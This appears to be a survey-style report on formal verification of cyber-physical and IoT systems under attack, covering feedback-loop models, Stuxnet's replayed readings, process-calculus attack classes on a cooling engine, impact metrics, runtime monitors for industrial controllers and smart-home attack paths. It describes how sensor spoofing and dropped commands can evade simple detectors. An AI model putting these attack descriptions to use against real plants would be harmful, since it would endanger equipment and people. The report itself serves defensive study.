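# Formal Models of Cyber-Physical Attacks on IoT Systems and the Guarantees They Support for Machine Learning

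## Connected physical systems, the attacks on them, and what a guarantee says

A cyber-physical system is a set of computers and networks that sense and steer a physical process in a feedback loop. Examples include power grids, waterworks, cars, the cooling systems of large buildings, and many systems in the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of devices that sense or act on their surroundings over a network. An attack on such a system can cause physical damage, such as overflowing a tank or burning out a motor, as well as steal or corrupt data. Researchers in control theory and computer science therefore model the process, its controller and the attacker mathematically, and try to prove that no attacker of a given kind can drive the process into danger. Some of these systems now use neural networks, which makes the proofs harder because a network's behaviour is learned from training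 data rather than specified by an engineer.

### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical process the plant. Sensors measure it at regular instants and a network carries the readings to a controller. The controller computes commands, which travel back over the network to actuators such as valves, pumps and motors. These change the plant, and the next round begins. Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from the usual model of such a plant, which has two equations:

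x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + e(k)

Here k counts the sampling instants. The state x(k) lists the numbers that describe the plant at instant k (temperatures, levels, speeds), u(k) holds the commands to the actuators, and y(k) holds the sensor readings. The matrix A determines how the present state affects the next one, B determines how the commands affect the next state, and C determines how the readings depend on the state. The disturbance w(k) stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a leak or a gust of wind, and e(k) is the sensor error. The controller receives only y(k), not x(k).

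A water tank is about the smallest useful example. Let x be the level in centimetres, and let each step either add 2 cm (u = +1) or drain 2 cm (u = −1), so that A = 1, B = 2 and C = 1. Disturbances move the level by at most 0.5 cm per step, and the sensor reading is off by at most 1 cm. The controller fills the tank when the reading is below 90 and drains it otherwise; the tank overflows above 100. When the controller fills the tank, the true level is below 91, so one step later it is below 93.5. When it drains the tank, the level falls by at least 1.5. A level that starts below 93.5 therefore always stays below 93.5. A condition like this, true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an invariant, and many safety proofs consist mainly of finding one.

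### Where an attacker enters

An attacker on the network can change the readings on their way to the controller, or the commands on their way to the actuators. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, write both as added signals, and *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) puts the same terms into the state equations:

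x(k+1) = A x(k) + B (u(k) + a_u(k)) + w(k)

y_a(k) = C x(k) + e(k) + a_y(k)

The controller now receives y_a instead of y. This additive form also covers replacement, since an attacker who swaps a reading of 95 for one of 50 has added −45. Li and colleagues distinguish denial-of-service attacks, which block a link, from deception attacks, which alter the data and are usually designed to escape detection. Eavesdropping changes nothing in the plant, but the attacker can learn enough about the system from it to design a deception attack later.

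In Lanotte and colleagues' model, the attacker can read and replace sensor values, and can read, drop and replace commands. The model does not cover how the attacker gained this access. It treats direct tampering with a device, for example by electromagnetic interference, as equivalent to tampering with the device's messages.

The timing of an attack matters for physical systems in a way that it rarely does for data theft. Suppose that an attacker can replace the tank's reading with any number, but only for two steps. The level was below 93.5 and rises by at most 2.5 per step, so it ends below 98.5, and the controller then drains the tank. With a third step, the tank can overflow. If the same attacker starts when the level is 50, even ten steps bring it to no more than 75. Lanotte and colleagues note more generally that a system may tolerate an attack at one moment and fail under the same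 attack when a critical variable is near its peak. How long an attack must last also depends on the physics. In their examples, a chemical reactor may take minutes to rupture, a motor hours to burn out, and centrifuges days to break.

### Stuxnet

The centrifuges in that list are those at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which the malicious program Stuxnet attacked in the late 2000s. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Stuxnet was ultimately designed to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the people running the equipment. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from the code and from what outsiders knew of the plant.

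The earlier attack closed valves so that gas kept flowing into groups of centrifuges but could not leave, which raised the pressure. The malicious code first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so operators' screens and automatic alarms received normal readings. The legitimate control program kept running on false inputs, and its commands had no effect. In the notation above, the attacker had taken over both a_y and a_u. The security company Symantec reached the same conclusion about the replay from its own analysis of an early version. An alarm that checks only whether readings look normal cannot detect this attack, because the replayed values are normal readings from an earlier time.

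The later attack was cruder. In one run it raised the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. In the next, about a month later, it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes in all. Langner found that the code suspended the legitimate program during this attack, although many accounts say that it used the replay here too. The stored speed values stopped updating, so any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal speed. Langner argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out and avoided sudden mass destruction because it would have given them away. How much damage they did is uncertain, since the problems that inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had other causes. Industrial controllers remain a target. In August 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported a series of attacks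 on American water utilities.

### Three jobs for learned components

A learned component can serve as the controller. *From Data to Valves* (2026) documents a controller that runs on a device in a building and sets the chilled-water valves in the cooling system. It learns from the building's own data by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), inside a fixed safety envelope. Such deployments are still unusual. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies had reached a real building. It also describes a real-building deployment in which a learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based one during a two-month cooling season, without using more energy.

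*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the linear equation with a more general one for a plant under a neural controller. The state after x is x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ, where F describes the plant's own motion and may be nonlinear, u is the network, ε is any disturbance in a given set, and δ is the length of a time step. Since ε is unknown, each state can lead to many next states, and an analysis has to track all of them.

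The second job is estimating the state from rich sensors such as cameras. No simple matrix C connects a car's position to the pixels of an image, so a network has to estimate the position from the pixels. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train a network that computes a camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign. They certify that its error stays within a fixed bound for every camera position in a stated region. The guarantee holds only if the object is fully visible, clearly different positions give different images, and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise.

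Neural networks are also used to detect attacks. Much of the research on these anomaly detectors uses data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working purification plant with six stages that treats about five gallons a minute. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes the testbed's 2015 dataset as a long period of normal operation followed by 41 deliberate attacks, some stealthy and some obvious. Detectors need both the physical measurements and the network traffic, because an attack may leave traces in only one of them. A detector's mistakes don't directly open a valve, as a controller's can, but they can let an attack continue or send operators looking for a fault that does not exist.

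### What a guarantee says

With these pieces in place, a safety guarantee is a sentence with several quantifiers. Let X be the set of allowed starting states, W and E the allowed disturbances and sensor errors, Γ the class of attacks under consideration, and S the set of safe states. The guarantee reads:

for every x(0) in X, every sequence w in W, every sequence e in E, every attack a in Γ, and every instant k: x(k) is in S.

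The guarantee covers only the members of the sets that follow each "for every". If Γ contains only the attack that does nothing, the guarantee is ordinary safety, and the tank satisfies it. If Γ instead contains all attacks that shift the reading by at most d centimetres, the controller may keep filling until the true level is just under 91 + d, and one more step can take it to just under 93.5 + d. The guarantee is therefore true for d up to 6.5 and false for any larger d. If the attacker can send any reading for any length of time, no threshold in the controller can keep the tank safe.

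A larger Γ makes the guarantee stronger, because a guarantee against a class implies one against every smaller class inside it. It also makes the guarantee harder to prove, since one successful attack in the class refutes it. Lanotte and colleagues describe a class by listing which devices the attacker may touch, in what way and at which instants. Each class has a most powerful attack, and they prove that a system that tolerates this attack also tolerates every other attack in the class and in all weaker classes, which makes guarantees easier to prove. Guarantees are harder to compare when neither class contains the other. For example, the tank survives a permanent 6 cm shift, and it survives arbitrary readings for two steps, but neither fact implies the other.

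Staying in S can also be too weak a requirement, because a car that never starts meets it. Akinwande and colleagues therefore call a system safe only if it avoids the unsafe states and reaches a goal set within the time allowed.

Many results concern a single component. For a network f, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes as standard the specification that every input in a region D_in gives an output in a region D_out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a component result helps the whole system only if the components' guarantees fit together. For example, a certified bound on a camera's position error is useful to a braking system once someone has shown that the brakes work in time for every error up to that bound.

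Everything above concerns a model of the system. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish abstract guarantees, which hold for a model, from operational guarantees, which hold for the real system in its real surroundings. An abstract guarantee implies an operational one only if the assumptions linking the model to the system are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, and found that authors often underspecify sensing and perception and rarely state what they assume about neural components. Their survey excluded security papers, so it doesn't show how carefully those papers state their assumptions about attackers.

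### Proofs, estimates and tests

A proof covers every behaviour of the model, including the infinitely many that nobody simulates. For example, Lanotte and colleagues proved by hand that their model of an engine with a cooling circuit never deadlocks, becomes unsafe or raises an alarm while nobody attacks it, however long it runs.

They then checked the same property with UPPAAL SMC, a program that estimates probabilities by simulating a model many times. It found, at a confidence level of 99%, that runs of up to 1,000 time steps have the property with probability 0.99. The standard Chernoff–Hoeffding bound gives the number of simulations needed as N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²), where α is the accepted chance of a wrong estimate and ε is the accepted error in the probability. With both at 0.01, N is 26,492, the maximum they report. Checking each property took about 15 minutes, far less effort than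 a proof by hand. But the estimate covers only the first 1,000 steps and allows for failure in about one run in a hundred. Such failures matter more in security than elsewhere, because an attacker may search for a bad case that a random disturbance would seldom hit.

A test is weaker still, because one failure can refute a guarantee but a pass settles only the cases tried. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this distinction to camera-driven systems. Its method divides the set of starting states into cells and simulates many samples from each. One confirmed unsafe run falsifies a cell, while a cell with no failing sample stays unresolved until further analysis bounds every state the system can reach from it. The method resolved the entire state space of an emergency-braking problem, 38% of which an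 earlier verifier had left unresolved. The result is about a learned model of the camera's images, so it applies to a real car only as far as that model is accurate.

The 41 attacks on the water testbed are tests in the same sense. Even if a detector catches all of them, we can't infer whether it would catch a new attack without some assumption about how that attack resembles the 41.

### Sound and complete verification

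Programs called verifiers produce most proofs about neural networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the two standard terms for judging them, "sound" and "complete". A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it reports every true property as proved. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete.

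A verifier can be sound and still fail to prove a true property, as a small network shows. The network computes f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. This is the absolute value of x, so f(x) is always at most 1.5. A quick verifier that bounds each term separately finds that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can only conclude that the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to decide whether f(x) can exceed 1.5. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one term is zero on each half, and the bound drops to 1, which proves the property. Branch-and-bound verifiers keep splitting the problem until they prove the property on every piece or find a counterexample. *Closing the Loop* extends the method from single networks to a network and its plant together. The number of pieces can become very large. For common types of network, complete verification is NP-complete, which means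 that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

Verifiers give three kinds of answer: the property holds, it fails (with an input that shows the failure), or the verifier ran out of time or could not tell. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, this annual competition awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for an undecided result, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a failure has to produce the input, and the organisers run the network on it. They cannot check a false proof this directly, so it is discovered only if somebody else finds a counterexample.

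## Writing sensor and actuator attacks as programs

A guarantee against every attack in a class requires an exact definition of an attack. Lanotte and colleagues define attacks as programs. They write the controller, the intrusion detector and the attacker in one small language, run all three alongside a model of the plant, and compare what an observer can see with and without the attacker.

The language is a process calculus, a notation for building concurrent programs from a few operations (send, receive, wait, choose, run in parallel), with exact rules for every step a program can take. Lanotte and Merro had already designed one for networks of smart devices in *A Semantic Theory of the Internet of Things*, but without an attacker. The calculus with attackers is "hybrid" because its programs run alongside a plant whose variables are real numbers.

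### The plant and the programs around it

The physical half of a system has a state, which holds the current value of every state variable, sensor and actuator. It also has an environment, which stays fixed and consists of six things:

- an evolution map, from the current state and actuator settings to the set of possible next states;
- a measurement map, from the state to the set of possible sensor readings;
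- an uncertainty for each state variable, which limits how far it can stray from the model in one step;
- a maximum error for each sensor;
- a safety set, which contains the states that do no harm;
- an invariant set, outside which the system halts for good.

The two maps replace the matrices A, B and C of the linear model, but they need not be linear. They return sets of values because nobody knows the disturbances and sensor errors in advance. The invariant set limits where the plant can run, but it becomes an invariant in the sense of the water tank example only once someone proves that the system never leaves it.

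Time passes in slots. Within a slot, programs read sensors, write to actuators and exchange messages. A step called "tick" then ends the slot for all of them at once, and the plant moves to its next state. The attacker can do three things that honest programs cannot: sniff a sensor value, drop a command on its way to an actuator, or forge a value for a sensor or an actuator. If there is nothing to drop in a slot, the attacker's program carries on in the next one. The rules give the attacker priority over the controller, so a forged reading also blocks the true one.

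An observer can see four kinds of event: time passing, messages on public channels (including alarms), a violation of the safety set, and a halt, which the calculus calls a deadlock. The observer cannot see an engine's temperature or its sensor readings. Tampering that makes an engine run hotter therefore does not count as an attack if the engine stays within the safety set and no message changes.

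The calculus assumes that the attacker has already gained access to the system, whether through a controller exposed to the internet or through a chain of weaker devices. *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016), the original version of the work, let a designer mark some devices as secured against all attacks. It did not assume that every device is secured, because battery-powered devices on wireless networks lack the energy to encrypt every packet. The later version drops the marking for simplicity. A designer can get the same effect by considering only attacks that do not target those devices.

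### An engine with one slot to spare

The running example is an engine with a cooling system. The engine's temperature starts at 0 degrees. In each time slot it rises by 1 degree if the coolant is off and falls by 1 degree if the coolant is on, give or take 0.4. The sensor's reading is within 0.1 degrees of the true temperature. A counter called stress goes up by one for every slot in which the temperature is above 9.9, and otherwise resets to 0. The engine is unsafe when the counter reaches 5, and it halts if the temperature leaves the range from 0 to 50.

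In slightly simplified notation, the controller is:

Ctrl = read temp(x) . if x > 10 then Cooling else tick . Ctrl

The cooling process switches the coolant on for five slots and then queries the intrusion detector, which reads the same sensor. If the reading is still above 10, the detector raises an alarm and signals the controller to keep cooling for another five slots. Otherwise, it signals the controller to stop cooling.

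The proof that this engine is safe when nobody attacks it needs only a little arithmetic. Because of the sensor error, the controller can miss a temperature of up to 10.1, and one slot later the engine may be at 11.5. Five slots of cooling remove between 3 and 7 degrees, so the temperature is above 2.9 and at most 8.5 when the coolant goes off, and the detector raises no alarm. The worst case for the stress counter is the run of temperatures 10.1, 11.5, 10.9, 10.3, 9.7. Four of these are above 9.9, so the counter reaches 4, with one slot to spare, and then resets.

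The same run shows how wrong the model could be without consequences. If the uncertainty is δ instead of 0.4, the run's fifth value is 8.1 + 4δ, which stays at or below 9.9 as long as δ is at most 0.45. Lanotte and colleagues prove that an engine with any uncertainty between 0.4 and 0.45 shows no new observable behaviour, and that one with more than 0.45 does. They regard this 0.05 margin as room for an attacker to degrade the system unobserved.

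### Three attacks on the engine

One attack drops a single command. It acts only in slot m:

A = tick^(m−1) . drop cool(x) . if x = off then forge cool(off) else stop

The program waits for m − 1 slots, then intercepts any command sent to the coolant in slot m. It passes on "off" and discards "on". The attack is harmless up to m = 8 because, even if the engine heats by 1.4 degrees per slot, it is still too cool for the controller to have sent a command. For every m above 8, Lanotte and colleagues prove that the engine can become unsafe in slot m + 4 and may then keep heating until it halts at 50 degrees.

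The controller causes this as much as the attack does, because it sends "on" once and then counts slots as if the coolant were running. The detector raises its alarm one slot after the engine becomes unsafe and repeats it every five slots, but its instruction to keep cooling does not make the controller resend the command. If the controller sent the command in every slot, the same attack could still push the counter to 5, but only temporarily.

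These results show what can happen. To estimate how often, the team simulated the attacked engine with the same UPPAAL SMC settings as the healthy one (99% confidence, up to 1,000 slots), for attack slots up to 300. The attack slot coincided with an "on" command in about 9.6% of runs, and the system halted about as often. An attacker who attacks at a fixed time without watching the sensor therefore succeeds roughly one time in ten.

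A more patient attacker freezes the reading. Starting in some slot m after the eighth, it sniffs the sensor until the reading is 10 or lower, then forges that same reading from then on, so the coolant never comes on again. The detector reads the sensor only at the end of a cooling round, so without new rounds nothing triggers an alarm. If a round is already under way, the detector receives the frozen reading too. The proof shows that the engine can first become unsafe in slot m + 5 and does not recover afterwards. In the simulations, the engine was unsafe in that slot in about 10% of runs. The estimated probability that it had halted by slot m + 80 was 0.99, as was the estimated probability of no alarm in 1,000 slots. Stuxnet's attack on the rotor speeds similarly left operators with stale values.

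A detector that checked for constant readings would probably catch this attack, since a real sensor with an error of 0.1 rarely returns the same value for long. Lanotte and colleagues deliberately kept their detector basic and note that a designer can easily replace it with a better one. But tolerance depends on the detector as well as the plant, so a new detector requires new proofs of tolerance.

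The last of the three attacks lowers the reading by 4 degrees during the first n slots. Up to n = 8 it is harmless, because the engine doesn't need cooling that early. At n = 9 it can cause a violation that goes undetected. Suppose the engine heats as fast as it can. In slot 9 it is at 11.2 degrees, but the controller receives a reading of about 7.2 and does not start cooling. In slot 10 the engine reaches 12.6, the attack is over, and cooling starts. If the engine then cools as slowly as it can, its temperatures in slots 11 to 14 are 12.0, 11.4, 10.8 and 10.2. The stress counter reaches 5 in slot 14 and stays there in slot 15. The detector reads the sensor in slot 15, when the engine is down to 9.6, so it raises no alarm.

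For n of 10 or more, the proved window of possible violations runs from slot 14 to slot n + 11. When the attack stops, the engine may be as hot as 15.5 degrees, and cooling it below 9.9 can take ten slots. The simulations by Lanotte and colleagues do not support their claim that the detector notices this longer attack within two slots. No alarms sounded during the attack, which makes sense because the controller and the detector were receiving the readings of a healthy engine. In the eleven slots after the attack, the engine was unsafe in about 67% of runs, but an alarm sounded in only about 13%.

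Some of the estimated probabilities are hard to reconcile with the model in the proofs. For n = 9, the simulations give a 0.62 probability that the engine is unsafe in slot 14. In the calculus, the engine can be unsafe then only if the temperature exceeds 9.9 by slot 9, after just eight steps that average 1 degree each. If the disturbances are independent and uniform over the allowed range, the temperature gets that high in about one run in 800. The simulated model probably counts slots or stress slightly differently, so its probabilities are better treated as rough estimates, though the proofs do not depend on them.

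Simulation was the team's second choice. They also tried several tools that explore every behaviour of a model, including PRISM and the standard version of UPPAAL, but these need a grid of temperatures, and the computing resources required grow exponentially as the grid gets finer. Simulating only the extreme disturbances would have missed the worst case, which passes through 10.1 and 11.5 degrees, because steps of exactly 0.6 or 1.4 degrees always keep the temperature at an even number of tenths.

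### Tolerance and the most powerful attack of a class

Write M for a system without an attacker and M ∥ A for the same system with the attack A running beside it. A trace is a sequence of observable events. The system tolerates A if every trace of M ∥ A is also a trace of M, which Lanotte and colleagues write as

M ∥ A ⊑ M

If the inclusion fails, they record the window of slots in which the attack can produce new behavior. This window can differ considerably from the attacker's active period. Dropping the command takes one slot, but the effects begin four slots later and never end.

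Under this definition, a system counts as tolerant of an attack that adds no new traces, even if the attack removes behaviour, for instance by silencing an alarm that would sometimes have sounded. This does not matter for the engine, because its detector never raises an alarm in normal operation, but it would matter for a system whose alarms report ordinary faults.

A class of attacks is a function C that maps each kind of interference with each device (reading from it or writing to it) to the set of slots in which that interference is permitted. For the attack that drops a coolant command, C gives {m} for both dropping and forging coolant commands, and the empty set for everything else. One class is weaker than another if each of its sets is a subset of the other's corresponding set.

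The most powerful attack of a class, Top(C), may do everything that the class allows. In each permitted slot it can forge any real number, drop whatever arrives, do this any number of times, or do nothing. It makes these choices nondeterministically, which means that every possible choice belongs to some trace. No real attacker has this power, since it amounts to always guessing right. But it makes the central proof short. By induction on the length of a trace, Lanotte and colleagues show that whatever M can do next to an attack A from the class, or from a weaker one, it can also do next to Top(C). If the system tolerates Top(C), then

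traces of M ∥ A ⊆ traces of M ∥ Top(C) ⊆ traces of M

and so it tolerates A as well. If the system does not tolerate Top(C), there is still a useful result: no attack in the class can have effects outside the window in which Top(C) has them.

However, a failed test gives little information about any particular attack. One example is the class of attacks that tamper with the coolant in a single slot m. Dropping a command is harmless up to m = 8, but Top(C) can instead forge an "on" command in those early slots, when the engine is barely warm, and push the temperature below zero, so that the system halts within three slots. There is no alarm because the detector does not check for low temperatures. The test result is correct for the class, which contains an attack that bad, but it is too pessimistic for the dropped command. Lanotte and colleagues say that there is no way to estimate in advance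 how loose the bound will be.

A more basic limitation is that a class specifies which devices an attacker touches and when, but not how much the attacker can change a value. The engine tolerates eight slots of readings that are 4 degrees too low, but the corresponding class allows any forged reading in those slots. A single false reading of 50 in the first slot would start the coolant at 0 degrees and halt the engine. Guarantees against bounded attacks need other methods, such as the safety margins in differential dynamic logic that *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) studies.

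Lanotte and colleagues measure the impact of attacks that a system does not tolerate. The impact is the smallest extra uncertainty that would let an unattacked engine show all the behaviour of the attacked one. Lowering the reading has an impact of 0 for eight slots, about 0.23 for nine and 0.4 for ten. An engine whose reading is too low for nine slots therefore behaves no worse than an unattacked engine whose temperature can stray by 0.63 degrees per slot instead of 0.4. Freezing the reading has an impact of 8.5. Here too, the impact of Top(C) is an upper limit for the whole class.

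Proofs of tolerance can also remain valid when other parts of the system change. Trace inclusion still holds after a designer adds a second system with its own plant and devices, or a program that only exchanges messages, such as a display that receives the engine's alarms. The inclusion can fail if the new program reads the sensors. Two readings of the same temperature may differ within the sensor error, and a program that passes them on makes the difference visible.

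### A distance for attacks on IoT sensors

The yes-or-no comparison shows whether an attack can cause a new event, but not how likely it is to do so. Many IoT sensors occasionally give wrong readings without any attacker, so the possibility of a false alarm does not by itself indicate an attack. *Towards a formal notion of impact metric for cyber-physical attacks* (Lanotte, Merro and Tini, 2018) therefore replaces this comparison with a distance between 0 and 1.

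The distance comes from a matching game. Each move of one system needs an answering move by the other, and the distance between them is determined by the move that is hardest to answer. A move can have a random result, since a sensor reading is random, so the game has to compare probability distributions. If Δ and Θ are two distributions over states and d is the distance between single states, their distance is

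K(d)(Δ, Θ) = min over ω of Σ ω(s, t) · d(s, t)

where ω ranges over all the ways of pairing the outcomes of Δ with those of Θ so that the probabilities add up. The best pairing matches similar outcomes as far as possible, and the distance is what remains. Internal steps that an observer cannot see don't count as differences.

The game runs for a chosen number k of time steps, so two systems can be compared over a limited period, such as an hour of operation. The distance never decreases as k grows. A system tolerates an attack if the distance between the attacked and unattacked systems is 0 for every k. Otherwise, the attack has a window that starts when the distance first rises above 0 and ends when it reaches its maximum. This maximum is the attack's impact. Unlike trace inclusion, the game runs in both directions, so it also detects attacks that only suppress behaviour.

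The example is a burglar alarm for three rooms. Each room has a motion sensor with its own small controller, and a manager sounds the alarm if any controller reports an intruder. Suppose the sensor in an empty room falsely reports a person with probability p in each slot, and an attacker forges such reports for j slots. The attacked controller reports an intruder in every slot. An unattacked controller does so only if its sensor errs in all j slots, which has probability p^j. The impact of the attack is therefore 1 − p^j. With p = 0.01, the impact is 0.99 after one slot and 0.9999 after two. The same formula gives the impact of an attack that hides a real burglar, with p as the probability of a missed intruder.

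The distance is close to 1 whenever the attacked system almost certainly behaves differently, however much harm results. A false alarm in an empty room and a burglar who walks in unnoticed can therefore have the same impact. The model is also simpler than the engine's. Rooms fill and empty arbitrarily, there are no actuators, and nothing the controllers do affects the physical state, so it can't describe an attack that works through the feedback loop. *Formal Impact Metrics for Cyber-physical Attacks* (2021) partly addresses the first problem. Its metrics combine the severity of the damage within a given time and the probability that the attack succeeds, with particular emphasis on stealthy attacks.

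The main attraction of the 2018 distance is that it composes. If an attack has impact p₁ on one system and p₂ on another in the same physical environment, its impact on the two together is at most

p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

The two systems escape the attack with probabilities 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, so the chance that both escape is at least the product, and the formula is 1 minus that product. Impacts of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, give at most 0.28. Adding programs that do not read the attacked sensors does not increase the impact at all. The manager of the burglar alarm receives only messages from the controllers, so the impact on the whole alarm is no greater than on the one controller whose sensor is under attack. It is therefore enough to analyse that controller, however many rooms the building has.

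### Enforcing correct commands while the system runs

A designer can use the results so far to determine whether an attack does harm, but not to stop it. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2020), later work by the same group, adds a defence with its own guarantees against malware inside the programmable logic controllers that run industrial plants. These small computers repeat a scan cycle in which they read the sensors, run their program and send commands. The malware can forge or drop commands, misreport readings and tamper with messages between controllers, and copies in several controllers can work together.

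The defence is a monitor on a separate device between each controller and everything else. An algorithm generates the monitor from a description of correct behaviour, written as a regular expression over the controller's actions, in time polynomial in the size of that description. The monitor is a finite-state machine that can let an action pass, suppress it, or insert another. If a controller departs from the description, the monitor suppresses its actions until the end of the scan cycle and then carries out a correct sequence itself. Lanotte and colleagues prove that such a monitor leaves correct runs unchanged (transparency), prevents incorrect ones (soundness), and never makes a controller hang.

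*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) applies this to a simplified version of the water treatment testbed with three tanks. One desirable property is that the third tank's pump never runs without enough water, since running dry can damage it. If malware in that tank's controller sends "on" when the tank is nearly empty, the monitor suppresses the command. The paper tests an implementation against five pieces of malware, using a simulated plant, open-source controllers on Raspberry Pi computers and monitors on reprogrammable chips. The journal version is *Industrial Control Systems Security via Runtime Enforcement* (2023).

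The proofs assume that the monitor has no internet or USB connection, that a secure channel links it to its controller, and that nobody reconfigures it while it runs. The controller must also finish its work in less than half of the maximum cycle time, so that the monitor has time to intervene. The monitor still has to be protected, but the authors argue that this is easier than protecting the controller. The monitor is a small device that never changes and enforces only a few properties based on the physics of the plant, while the controller does all the rest and needs regular updates over exposed connections.

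A monitor of this kind observes a controller's actions and ignores its code, so one monitor can serve any controller with the same set of actions. In principle that includes a neural network, and the guarantee would hold without any proof about the network. However, the controllers in these papers are short hand-written programs, and their sensors report only whether a tank is low, high or in between. A network that reads camera images has no such short list of inputs to build a regular expression from.

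The paper also excludes attacks that alter a sensor's signal on the network or inside the sensor, including two of the three attacks on the engine. If an attacker freezes the temperature reading before it reaches the monitor, the monitor receives the same false value as the controller. Leaving the coolant off is correct for that value, so the monitor allows it.

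## Attacks that pass through several devices

In the attacks described so far, the attacker was already on the network and reached one plant through its own sensors and actuators. Many attacks need several steps on different devices. In an automated house, some of those steps need no action by the attacker, because one device can trigger another.

### Trees and graphs of steps

An attack tree is a common notation for multi-step attacks. Its root is the attacker's goal, and each goal above the leaves splits into subgoals. The attacker needs all the subgoals at an AND node and any one of them at an OR node. For example, the goal "a window stands open while the house is empty" requires that the owner is away AND that the window opens. The window opens if the attacker commands its motor OR if an automatic rule opens it because the room is hot. If each leaf has a cost, adding costs at AND nodes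 and taking the lowest at OR nodes gives the minimum cost of an attack. A plain attack tree doesn't represent when events happen, so it can count the goal as reached even if the house is empty on one day and the room is hot on another.

An attack graph adds the order of events. Its nodes are situations and its edges are steps, each with preconditions and effects:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
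|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the heater's account | account reachable from the internet, weak password | attacker controls the heater |
| Attacker switches the heater on | attacker controls the heater | heater on |
| Room warms up | heater on, window closed | temperature above the rule's threshold, after a while |
| Rule fires | temperature above the threshold | window open |

The attacker does nothing in the last two steps. *Jumping the Air Gap* (Agadakos, Chen and colleagues, 2017) models such partly digital, partly physical attack paths among the IoT devices in a home.

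Attack graphs for ordinary computer networks usually assume that an attacker never loses anything they have gained. Each fact then becomes true at most once, which keeps the graph small. Physical facts don't fit this assumption, since a warm room cools when the heater goes off. A search for physical attacks therefore has to track time and allow facts to become false.

### From a catalogue entry to a formal pattern

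MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of the individual steps attackers take against industrial control systems. It groups these techniques by purpose, such as initial access, movement between machines and impairing process control. One technique is sending false reporting messages, as Stuxnet did when it replayed readings.

Nobody can prove or refute such an entry, because it is prose about attacks in general. A formal pattern has variables for the devices, limits on timing, and a physical effect that either occurs in a model or does not. For false reports, it could be:

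Spoof(s, c, v, t, d)

- requires: sensor s reports to controller c, and the attacker can write to that link at time t;
- action: from t to t + d, c receives v instead of the reading from s;
- effect: by t + d, the quantity that s measures has left its safe range.

In the water tank example that opens this report, the pattern can succeed only if d is at least 3 steps. An attack class specifies the devices and the times. A pattern also includes the forged value and a claim about the damage, so a tool can check the pattern against a particular plant.

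### Heat as a link between devices

The heater and window example comes from *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018). An attacker who controls only the heater can get the window opened, because another app opens it when the house is hot. The two apps exchange no messages and are linked only through the air in the room, a connection that neither app's code mentions.

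A small transition system makes the path explicit. A state consists of the room temperature, the heater (on or off) and the window (open or closed), and the owner is away throughout. The system starts at (20, off, closed) and has three kinds of move:

- attack: the heater goes from off to on;
- time: ten minutes pass, and the temperature rises by 2 degrees if the heater is on and stays the same if it is off;
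- rule: if the temperature is above 25 and the window is closed, the window opens before any more time passes.

A state is unsafe if the window is open. Without the attack move, the system never leaves its starting state, so it is safe. With it, a search that tries every move from every state it reaches finds this path:

(20, off, closed) → attack → (20, on, closed) → time → (22, on, closed) → time → (24, on, closed) → time → (26, on, closed) → rule → (26, on, open)

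The attack takes half an hour and one command. Each app is harmless alone, because the heater has no effect on the window without the rule, and the rule never fires in a room that stays at 20 degrees. Checking apps one at a time would therefore miss the problem. The path also suggests a repair, which is to let the rule fire only when somebody is at home.

### What analyses of smart-home apps found

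Model checkers automate this kind of search. They explore the states of a finite model and either confirm a property or return a path that violates it. In 2018, three research groups applied automated analysis to apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. Samsung has since retired the version of the platform that ran these apps, so the counts below describe past software. The ways the apps interfere are not specific to it.

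*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) extracts a state model from an app's source code and checks it against 35 properties, such as "the door must always be locked when the user is not home". Nine of 65 apps violated at least one property, and all nine were among the 30 contributed by users rather than the 35 reviewed by Samsung. *Soteria* also checked 28 groups of apps that a household might install together, and three groups, with 17 apps in all, violated 11 properties. In one of the paper's examples, a smoke-alarm app opens the water valve for the sprinklers, and a leak detector closes the valve when the sprinklers wet the floor.

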